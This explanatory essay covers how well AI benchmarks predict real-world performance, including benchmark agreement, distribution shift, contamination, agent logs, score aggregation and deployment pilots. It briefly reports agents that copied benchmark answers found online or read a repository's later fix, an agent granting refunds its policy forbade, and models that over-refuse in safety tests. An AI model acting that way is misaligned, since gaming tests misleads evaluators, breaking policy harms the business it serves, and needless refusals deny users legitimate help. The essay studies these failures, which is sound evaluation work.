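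In the deep world, a high index is good evidence that a model will do well on a buyer's unusual task, but in the contingent world it is weak evidence if no developer has worked on that task. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own domain.

### How both findings can be true

The correlation between two tests depends on how much the models differ in strength. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of its general strength and an independent effect specific to that test. If strength has variance $\sigma_S^2$ across the models and the specific effects have variance $\sigma_U^2$, the correlation between scores on two tests is

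$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_U^2}$$

With standard deviations of 10 points for strength and 5 for the specific effects, the correlation is $100/125 = 0.8$. On the same tests, it falls to $9/34$, or about 0.26, among similar models whose strengths have a standard deviation of only 3 points, and to zero among equally strong models.

Real comparisons often include models of very unequal ability. Epoch's data for one benchmark, for example, range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. This year's leading models are much closer in ability, so a buyer choosing between them should expect less agreement between tests. The same caution applies to accuracy on the line, the pattern among image classifiers.

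In real data, the agreement shrinks but does not disappear when researchers adjust for rough measures of strength. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the first principal component as largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size in that study lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers rarely publish the size of newer models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This lowered the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to about 60%. Models of the same size or release date can still differ in strength, so some of the remaining agreement may also come from strength.

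Zhu also tested whether one index contains everything useful for a forecast. He predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agent work from the other eleven benchmarks, using either one factor or three. With the simple linear methods that fitted best, using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 compared with one (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. Using several scores instead of one index may therefore improve a forecast slightly.

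### Rankings after equal practice

Rankings can also disagree because models have been trained on different amounts of material relevant to a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out that developers increasingly train models on material relevant to popular tests. This is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it can make one model look better than another only because it was trained on more of this material.

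In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training data before testing it, to even out differences in preparation. They used 61 models and 24 benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average tau was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ordered roughly 24% of pairs differently. With it, tau rose to 0.76, according to a third-party summary of the paper, which lowers that share to about 12%.

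Equal practice also made the score table essentially rank one: each score was nearly the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. A smaller follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), made rankings on two sets of mathematics problems more consistent without using the benchmarks' training data.

These results are compatible with those of Boglioni and colleagues, who also gave their models equal fine-tuning but tested them on datasets not used in it, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model does on a test after being fine-tuned for that test. Zhang and colleagues still consider ordinary testing useful for judging whether a model is ready for deployment. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records can therefore put more trust in rankings made after fine-tuning. A hospital that will use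 the model without fine-tuning should expect the weaker agreement.

### From news reports to clinical notes

Agreement also depends on how much the new data differ from the old. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models pick out time expressions and event words from text, such as "Monday" and "announced" in "Monday the company announced a merger". It covered six models with seven styles of prompt, or 42 configurations. The basic test used sentences from news reports. Other tests used sentences with misspellings or replaced words, whole documents, and clinical notes from hospitals. Models also did a combined task in which they had to find times and events together.

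A configuration that beat another on the basic test usually beat it on the milder shifts too. This was much less likely on clinical notes, especially for event words, where the ranking of configurations correlated negatively with their rankings on other tests. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and wrongly chosen words.

| Model and prompt | Events, news | Events, clinical notes | Times, news | Times, clinical notes |
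|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, with examples | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, with examples | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, with instructions only | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Moving from news reports to hospital documents lowered Llama 4 Maverick's score on events from 0.82 to 0.23 but slightly raised its score on times, although the two tasks are closely related. The drop is probably due in part to what counted as an event. The most common event words were "said" and "talks" in the news reports and "admission" and "discharge" in the hospital documents, where the labels also included "the floor". If the people who labelled the two collections had different ideas of what an event is, this is partly a concept shift, and a model that learned the news definition well would do worse on the hospital documents.

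The examples in the prompts came from news reports. Compared with instructions alone, they raised the event score on news for all six models but lowered it on clinical notes for five of them. The examples can't fully explain why the rankings on clinical notes disagreed with most of the others, because the same disagreement appeared among configurations without examples. Larger models did not solve the problem either. From the 3-billion- to the 123-billion-parameter version of Mistral, with examples in the prompt, the event score rose from 0.68 to 0.82 on news but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on clinical notes.

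### Safety benchmarks with the same name

Safety benchmarks agree with each other less than capability benchmarks do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, removed some that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and analysed the remaining 48. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning or bias, and compared the model rankings.

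Scores on capability benchmarks meant to measure the same concept agreed consistently, but they often agreed just as well with scores on benchmarks of other capabilities. Correlations between safety benchmarks of the same type, such as refusal, bias or unsafe content detection, varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A good score on one bias benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another.

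Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Recent commercial model releases often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark.

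Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same score format predicted agreement between results better than testing the same concept did. Benchmarks that use another language model to grade free-form answers mostly formed a separate group. Two safety tests can therefore give similar results because they are scored the same way.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because bias may be several different problems that share a name, which no single test could cover. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability, which may explain much of the agreement among capability benchmarks. But the results do show that testing only one side of a problem can mislead a developer. Models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests for needless refusals, so a developer who looked only at the first would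 favour overcautious models.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. It can raise scores on several benchmarks at once, because one large collection of web pages may contain questions from many benchmarks. Suppose a model would answer 60% of new questions correctly on each of three tests but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions in each. It will score about 70% on all three, but this agreement is not evidence that it would score 70% on new questions.

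In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models try to fix real bugs in open-source software. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so high scores could reflect memory. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

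Outsiders have trouble checking for contamination. Boglioni and colleagues tried two detection methods on their models and got mostly inconclusive results. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching them directly was still harder than the researchers had expected.

Agents can also find the answers during the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Some agents that were supposed to answer questions through web research found the benchmark's dataset online and copied from it. Others, working on SWE-bench, read the software's later history, which included the fix they were supposed to write. Keeping test questions out of the training data would not have prevented either.

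### The software around the model

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is made up of the prompts, tools and feedback loops that turn the model's text into actions. An evaluation harness runs the test and grades the result, though the boundary between scaffold and harness is often unclear. An agent's score therefore measures the model and this software together.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks on a standard harness and 90% on a harness that uses the model developer's own features for managing context. The 60% score is the one to compare with other models' scores, if those also came from the standard harness. A buyer who will use the developer's features may learn more from the 90% score. Neither score predicts how well the model will perform with different software.

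Even small changes to the software can affect results. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test on which installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%, and an analysis of SWE-bench in which better scaffolds raised performance by as much as 20%. In another set of cybersecurity tests, performance kept rising as agents were allowed to process more text, up to 50 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A test with a low limit would have underestimated what the same agents could do with a higher one.

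Companies also increasingly tune their models to work with their own scaffolds, so a model may do well in its maker's product but poorly in a researcher's open-source scaffold or in other software.

### What agents' logs reveal

Most agent benchmarks report only whether the agent succeeded. Researchers can check why it succeeded or failed by reading its log, which records the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and the software's responses. Kirgis and colleagues did this for τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up bookings, make changes and follow the airline's written policy.

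The researchers examined runs of 13 models and concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. The official answer conflicted with the policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had errors in the other eight. The researchers measured reliability as the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. The average was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so it must have been below 2% on the flawed ones.

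The search for flaws started with tasks that agents almost always failed, so it was better suited to finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. A separate team at Amazon had also checked the benchmark, and the two groups agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks.

Correcting the tasks improves internal validity, but a company also needs to know whether the agent will cope with real customers. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal reliability scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, for example by granting a refund the policy ruled out. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate either rate precisely. Still, real customers may push more often than the simulated ones did, and an airline that compared only the reliability scores would have missed this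 difference.

Checking an agent's logs and finished work can also reveal problems that a pass mark doesn't show. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which software maintainers would not have accepted about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests, often because the code was hard to read or didn't follow the project's standards. On web tasks, agents often get stuck on pop-ups and on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. If the agent will work on internal company pages that have neither, its benchmark score may understate how well it will do.

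Reading logs takes a lot of time, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it, but the models also make mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find flawed airline tasks, it flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 that their manual review had found. This made it useful for deciding which tasks people should check, but discarding every task it flagged would have removed twelve that the researchers considered sound.

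## Which datasets should be chosen, and how should their results be combined?

Tests only partly agree on how models rank, so the choice of tests can decide which model looks best. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured this in *The Benchmark Lottery* using SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages a model's scores on eight language tasks. They re-ranked more than 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and the rankings produced almost 60 different top threes.

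Many of these models were variants of one design, so very small differences in score may explain some of the changes in ranking. But rankings also changed across 19 tasks for 32 image models with more varied designs. The ranking on a single task had an average Kendall's tau of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks it was negative. Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because a new method has to suit the tasks researchers happen to have chosen. For example, seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve comparing two pieces of text, which favours models that can process both together.

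A company that knows what its model is for can choose tests to match that use.

### A procedure for choosing tests

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the intended use.
2. List the ways in which its settings may differ from the training data and from each other.
3. Find or build a dataset for each difference.
4. Keep some settings unseen until the end.
5. Fix the analysis before seeing the final results.

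Take an online shop whose model reads customer complaints and sends each one to one of ten departments. The shop has complaints from twelve countries and plans to open in several more. It wants to know how accurate the model will be in a new country, which is a more specific question than whether the model "understands complaints". For the second and third steps, the shop might draw up a table like this:

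| Difference | What could change | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Language, local laws, which department handles refunds | Complaints from countries absent from training |
| Time | New products, the holiday season | Complaints from the six months after the training data end |
| Population | Business customers, people writing in a second language | Enough complaints from each group for a separate score |
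| Equipment | Emails, app forms, transcribed phone calls | Complaints from each channel in each country |
| Users | Some offices check the model's choice, others accept it | None; this needs a pilot |
| Metric | A lost fraud report costs more than a lost delivery complaint | The same complaints, scored again with a cost for each mistake |

The shop should collect complaints from each channel in each country. If all the Polish complaints came through the app and all the Spanish ones by email, a lower score in Poland could be due to either the country or the channel.

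Staff in each country should label at least some of their own complaints, because local offices may assign them differently. The same sentence about a late refund may belong to the payments team in Spain and the delivery team in Poland. If head office labels all the complaints by one set of rules, the test will miss any such differences. A group of countries with the same language, products and complaint form also provides fewer independent tests than it has countries.

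For the fourth step, the shop could train on seven countries, use two to choose between versions of the model, and set three aside for the final test. It has to set aside whole countries, not a random sample of complaints. Three results are too few for a useful prediction interval, so the shop could also run leave-one-setting-out tests on the other nine countries, calculate the interval from those results, and check it against the last three.

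The plan for the fifth step should state the metric, how to combine results across countries, which groups get separate scores, the lowest acceptable result, and how to treat complaints that fit two departments. If the shop made these choices after seeing the results, it could probably find some combination that made the model look good.

### How existing collections make these choices

WILDS, the collection that includes the Camelyon17 tumour images and the wildlife photographs, was built around differences that occur in practice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, worked with specialists in each field to choose ten datasets, the split between training and test settings, and a scoring rule to suit each use. Five of them show the variety:

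| Data | What differs | Score | Comparison score | Score under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images | Hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Wildlife photographs | Camera site | F1, with every species counted equally | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Satellite images | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Product reviews | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
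| Online comments | Demographic group mentioned | Accuracy for the worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The datasets use different kinds of comparison scores. For the tumour and wildlife images, the scores come from new images taken at the training hospitals and camera sites. For the reviews and comments, they are averages over all reviewers or comments, so the gap shows how far the low end falls below the average.

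For the satellite images, Koh and colleagues made a more careful comparison by training a second model on a mixture that included images from the test period, then testing both models on the same later images. The second model scored higher, so the later images were not simply harder. If the shop's model did badly in Poland, the shop could run the same comparison by training another version partly on Polish complaints. If that version also did badly, the complaints would probably be hard to sort, and more varied training data from elsewhere would be unlikely to help.

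These gaps are not typical of distribution shift, because Koh and colleagues deliberately left out datasets where the shift caused little or no drop in performance, such as recognising objects from cars in different places and judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews from different users and years. This makes sense for a collection meant for developing better methods. But a company that wants a forecast should keep the settings where its model did well, since leaving them out would make the forecast too pessimistic.

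The BREEDS image datasets, by Santurkar and colleagues, test something narrower. According to Koh and colleagues, the training and test sets contain different subclasses of the same classes. For instance, a model might learn "dog" from spaniels and terriers and then have to recognise huskies as dogs. The shop could copy this design by leaving all complaints about electronics out of the training data and testing on them. Such a split makes clear what changed, but Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to artificial shifts need not carry over to real ones.

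Neither design separates changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and labels. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that most collections implicitly focus on changes in the inputs, and that findings about which methods work may not hold when the relation changes. They tested 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in the relation were the most common kind of shift. Five datasets are too few to show that this holds for tabular data in general. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* offers a wider range, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in fields such as finance, education and healthcare.

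Liu and colleagues' collection, WhyShift, classifies each shift by type. They also look for the regions of the input data where the relation between inputs and labels changes most. The shop could look in the same way for the kinds of complaint that two countries send to different departments. It could then agree on a common rule with both offices or tell the model which country a complaint comes from. Collecting more Spanish complaints would not teach the model Poland's rule.

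### Choosing a model without spoiling the test

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep one. If they choose it by its results in the test setting, that setting is no longer unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied this in DomainBed, their comparison of methods for coping with distribution shift. They trained 20 versions of each model, each with a different training configuration, repeated the whole study three times, and compared three ways of choosing a version. The table shows accuracy in the unseen setting, both averaged over seven datasets and for one of them, the coloured digits. IRM is a method for finding features that have the same relation to the label in every training setting.

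| Data used to choose the version | Ordinary training, all datasets | Best rival, all datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training settings | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training setting in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test setting | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

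On the coloured digits, IRM beat ordinary training by almost 12 points when the researchers used test-setting data to choose the model version, but not when they used held-out data from the training settings. A paper that reported only the first result could have presented IRM as a large improvement. The results probably differ because a version that relies on colour does well on data from the training settings, so labelled data from the test setting is needed to rule it out.

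Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose a version using some images and scored it on others, so the gain came from the chosen version being better suited to that setting, not just from luck on particular images. A shop with labelled Polish complaints can sensibly use them to choose a model for Poland, but it cannot use the resulting score to predict performance in a country where it has no labels.

Leaving out one training setting at a time did worse than using held-out data from all of them, but most of the difference came from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, the gap for ordinary training was less than one point.

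WILDS avoids the problem by reserving a third group of settings for choosing between versions. Its wildlife dataset, for example, has separate cameras for training, choosing and testing. Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three other methods under these rules. On nine of the ten datasets, none of the three was clearly better than ordinary training. On the tenth, which consists of online comments, a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group during training raised that group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

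Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, later found two ways in which information about the test setting could still leak into comparisons like DomainBed's. One is that most methods start from a network already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and many supposedly unseen settings also consist of ordinary photographs. On Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects, retraining only the network's last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and retraining all of it gave 65.5%, so the score came mostly from what the network had learned on ImageNet. On sketches, which look very different from ImageNet's photographs, retraining only the last layer gave 45.9% and retraining the whole network gave 77.1%.

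Test results can also leak into the choice of versions, because DomainBed's rules don't stop researchers from using earlier test results to narrow the range of versions they try. Yu and colleagues found that this helps less when each chosen model is tested in several new settings, because a version that happens to suit one setting may not suit the others. In one set of photographs, choosing by test results added 1.26 points with one test setting and 0.72 with three. They recommend testing each model in several settings and starting from networks trained without labels. When they compared ten methods again under stricter rules, the ranking changed.

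The first leak matters less to the shop than to researchers comparing training methods. If the shop's model starts from a language model that was trained on a lot of Polish text, the released version will have the same advantage in Poland. But the Polish result would be a poor guide to how the model will perform in a country whose language is rare on the web.

### How the winner can depend on the rule

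With the tests chosen, the shop still has to combine their results. Suppose it compares two models in four countries:

| | Ireland | Spain | Poland | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all complaints | 40% | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| Model A's accuracy | 93% | 92% | 91% | 75% |
| Model B's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 84% |

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over countries | 87.8% | 88.5% | B |
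| Mean weighted by number of complaints | 91.3% | 89.7% | A |
| Worst country | 75% | 84% | B |
| 10th percentile of countries, by interpolation | 79.8% | 85.8% | B |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 1.25 | 1.75 | A |

The weighted mean is the share of all complaints in these four countries that the model would sort correctly, so it suits a shop that only wants to reduce its total number of mistakes there. The plain mean counts each country equally and is a better starting point for forecasting how the model will do in a new one. The worst-country rule suits a shop that must serve every country tolerably well, though it can't guarantee a minimum accuracy in untested countries.

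A low percentile serves a similar purpose when there are hundreds or thousands of settings, such as the reviewers in WILDS, and it depends less on a single unusual setting. With only four countries, it is nearly the same as the worst score. Mean rank shows which model usually wins but ignores the size of the difference, so Model A's three small wins outweigh its nine-point loss in Greece.

Sampling error distorts the worst score and low percentiles more than the mean. If a model's true accuracy is 85% in every country and a shop tests it on 200 complaints from each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 82% with four countries and about 80% with twenty. Worst scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same cases. Similarly, if a model's true accuracy were 72% for every reviewer and the test included 50 reviews from each, its measured accuracy for the reviewer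 at the 10th percentile would be about 64%.

Averaging also requires scores on comparable scales. A program that plays Atari games can score far above human level on a few of them, and these scores can dominate its mean. Dehghani and colleagues report that researchers increasingly use the median for this reason, but that the mean and median can rank programs differently. They also describe a version of mean rank in which models in the same one-point band of accuracy share a rank.

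### Diverse tests make rankings less stable

Mean rank has another weakness: adding other models to the comparison can change whether A or B wins. Suppose the shop added three models that score about 80% in every country. They would rank below both A and B in Ireland, Spain and Poland. In Greece they would beat A but not B, so A would drop from second to fifth there. A's mean rank would rise to 2.0 while B's stayed at 1.75, making B the winner although neither model's accuracy had changed.

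*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) explains this by comparing benchmarks to elections, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Mean rank violates the condition that the order of candidates A and B should depend only on how each voter ranks A against B.

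The shop could instead compare the models two at a time and count how many countries each wins. Adding other models can't change the result between A and B, but the results may form a cycle. If three countries rank three models as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two countries to one. *Beyond Arrow (2026)* discusses a condition, published by Amartya Sen in 1966, that guarantees a consistent ranking from such comparisons. The benchmark maker can check whether the rankings satisfy it before relying on this method.

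Averaging the scores themselves avoids the problem of added models but makes the ranking depend on the scoring scale. Suppose the Greek office gives half marks for every wrongly sorted complaint. The scores there become 87.5% for A and 92% for B. B is still ahead in Greece, but A now has the higher mean over the four countries (90.9% to 90.5%).

Zhang and Hardt use "sensitivity" for the effect of such irrelevant changes and "diversity" for the amount of disagreement between tasks. Their research group, Social Foundations of Computation, reports that the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, based on seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. With no diversity, every task ranks the models in the same order, so any sensible rule will return that order, but the extra tasks add nothing to the ranking.

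The trade-off applies to a single ranking of several models, so the earlier advice to test on datasets that differ from each other still holds. Diverse tests are valuable for exposing shortcuts and for forecasting how one model will do in a new setting. A company can use them and still avoid most of the instability by choosing its rule and scale based on the intended use, comparing only the models it might buy, and looking at each country's result as well as the combined one.

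### Averages within a single benchmark

A single benchmark can hide the same kind of variation. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony to check how well a benchmark's average represents its parts. They first group questions on which a model gives similar predictions, then measure the model's accuracy in each group. Let $w_i$ be group $i$'s share of the questions, $a_i$ the accuracy in it and $\mu$ the overall accuracy. With $k$ groups, Harmony is

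$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i \propto w_i \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

where the $p_i$ add up to 1 and $b$ depends on how much the accuracies typically vary. Groups far from the average receive little weight. For three equally large groups with accuracies of 81%, 80% and 79%, Harmony is about 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. With accuracies of 85%, 80% and 50%, it is about 0.34.

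Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, which made the groups of similar questions more balanced. Accuracy changed little on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. A model's original PubMedQA score therefore depended partly on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contained. The researchers removed more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony, which would tend to change those scores more anyway, but they also separately checked the effect of the amount removed.

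Low Harmony doesn't always mean that an average is misleading. If a model is equally accurate on three groups that make up 90%, 5% and 5% of a benchmark, Harmony is only about 0.36, even though the average equals the accuracy on every group. A buyer who can get the model's accuracy on each group should look at those figures directly, and can weight them by how often each kind of question will come up in use.

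### Sampling and statistics in 445 benchmarks

Makers of language-model benchmarks often skip the steps that would support such a forecast. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers can't tell from the reported comparison whether a small lead is larger than chance would produce.

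The review also examined how benchmark makers selected their questions. Random sampling was used at least in part for 17.1% of the benchmarks. Another method, convenience sampling, takes whatever data are easy to get. It was the only method for 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several for another 27.0%. (The paper's recommendations give 27.0% as the total.) Data chosen this way can mislead. For example, mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them is poor evidence of how it will handle larger numbers.

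Benchmark makers also need to define the range of cases a benchmark should cover. More than half of the benchmarks (55.2%) did this at least partly, by deliberately picking items from a defined space of tasks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, so the figures may not describe the tests that leading developers use today.

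## What can a pilot in deployment-like conditions show?

Some offices check the model's choice of department while others accept it, and the online shop had no dataset for this difference between countries when it planned its tests. Old complaints can't show how staff will react to a model they have never used, but a pilot can, because staff use the model in their own work.

A pilot also shows the inputs as they arrive. People usually remove duplicates, blank files and images of the wrong body part from a stored dataset, but a working hospital produces all of these. The pilot also shows how the model fits into people's work. A correct pneumonia flag doesn't help a radiologist if it reaches her an hour after she has read the X-ray.

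A pilot can show how people use the model, which matters as much as the model itself. Suppose a radiologist alone finds 80% of pneumonia cases and the detector finds 90%. If their misses are independent and she follows up every case that either of them finds, together they catch 98%. If she simply accepts the detector's answer, they catch 90%, and if she ignores it, they catch 80%. The detector's test score is the same in all three situations. A pilot can also measure effects on outcomes, such as whether patients get treatment sooner or recover more often.

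*Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a 2026 editorial by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, reports that researchers have developed thousands of models for medical decisions over the past decade. Very few have gone through prospective validation (a test on cases that arrive after the test begins) or become part of routine care with a measurable effect on patients or costs.

### From recorded inputs to staged release

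Pilots differ in how far the model's outputs can affect people. A replay exposes nobody to the outputs, because the developer runs the model on everything a hospital recorded over some past period, in its original order and condition. This shows how often the model crashes, how many flags it would have raised each day and, where the final diagnoses are on file, how many of those flags would have been right. A replay takes little time, and its main risk is to patients' privacy. But it can't show how staff would have responded to the flags, and current patients may differ from those in the records.

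Replay works less well for agents. If an AI customer-service agent answers differently from the employee in the recording, the customer's next message no longer fits the conversation. Replay can therefore test each reply separately, but not a whole conversation.

In a silent trial, the model runs on live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. This uses current patients' data to test the connection to the hospital's systems, including delays, outages and changes in file format. Radiologists don't see the outputs, so the model can't influence the diagnoses it is compared with. A silent trial can't measure how people use the model. It can also create an ethical problem if a researcher notices that the model has found a collapsed lung that the doctors missed, so the hospital should decide beforehand who reviews the outputs and when to tell the doctors. An agent can run silently if the software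 records its proposed actions without carrying them out, but this usually tests only the first action, because later actions depend on the result of the first.

In supervised use, staff at a few sites see the outputs and make the final decision. The developer can now measure how often they accept a correct output, how often they overrule a wrong one, and how long each case takes. Mistakes can now harm patients if the staff don't catch them. Supervised use is weak evidence of the detector's effect on outcomes. If a hospital introduces the detector in January and waiting times are shorter in May, the end of the flu season may be the reason.

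A randomised trial deals with this problem by letting chance decide which patients or wards get the model. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, so a large enough difference in outcomes is evidence that the model caused it. But the trial would need about 3,200 patients with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed diagnoses from 10% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level.

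Randomising individual patients can also distort the comparison, because a doctor who learns from the detector's flags may read the other patients' X-rays differently. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but needs more patients, since patients on the same ward tend to have similar results. With 100 relevant patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, the number needed roughly doubles. The trial's average result describes only the participating hospitals and may hide harm to a small group of patients.

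Staged release gives the finished product to a growing share of users, for example 1%, then 10%, then everyone. It involves enough users to reveal failures that smaller trials miss. If the developer chooses the early users at random, the remaining users serve as a comparison group until they get the product too. But any failures affect real users. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses will cause about 30 failures in a stage of 30,000 uses unless someone notices and stops it. Each stage therefore needs a rule for when to stop and a working way to withdraw the model.

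### What a clean record proves

Suppose a pilot ends without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the $n$ cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A pilot of 3,000 cases without a failure is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the pilot can't show that. A single failure in the 3,000 cases would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 630. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 cases without a failure. Some of these can come from a silent trial if the failure is a mistake by the model alone, but not if it depends on how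 staff respond.

The calculation assumes that cases are independent, but cases from the same hospital seldom are. For example, a fault might occur only with a scanner that a quarter of hospitals use, and affect one in 200 cases at those hospitals. If all hospitals are equally busy, the average failure rate is 1 in 800. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean cases should rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. The table gives the actual probability of a clean record when hospitals are picked at random.

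| How the pilot divides its 3,000 cases | Probability of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 hospital with 3,000 cases | 75% |
| 3 hospitals with 1,000 cases each | 42% |
| 30 hospitals with 100 cases each | 4% |
| 300 hospitals with 10 cases each | 2.5% |

Testing more cases at a single hospital would hardly help, because three in four hospitals don't have the scanner. For faults like this one, the number of hospitals in the pilot matters more than the number of patients.

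The bound also holds only for conditions like the pilot's. Suppose the hospital ran its pilot during the day, but a fifth of the detector's future cases will arrive at night, when less experienced staff take the X-rays. The pilot gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the daytime failure rate, but no bound on the rate at night. If the failure rate at night were 1 in 100, the overall rate could be as high as 2.8 in 1,000, almost three times the pilot's bound.

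### Why pilots tend to look too good

Sites that volunteer for a pilot tend to give better results than typical ones, and the people who take part at each site are often those who like the idea. Suppose the detector makes a serious mistake in one case in 50. Keen radiologists who catch 90% of these mistakes let one through in every 500 cases. Busier or less interested colleagues who catch 60% let one through in every 125, so four times as many mistakes reach patients with the same detector.

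Staff may also be more careful because they know someone is watching, and the developer's engineers may fix problems that a paying customer would have to live with. A short pilot can miss the flu season, staff turnover and any tendency to check outputs less carefully as people get used to them. But it can also understate how much time the software saves, because staff who are still learning to use it may be slower in the first weeks than later.

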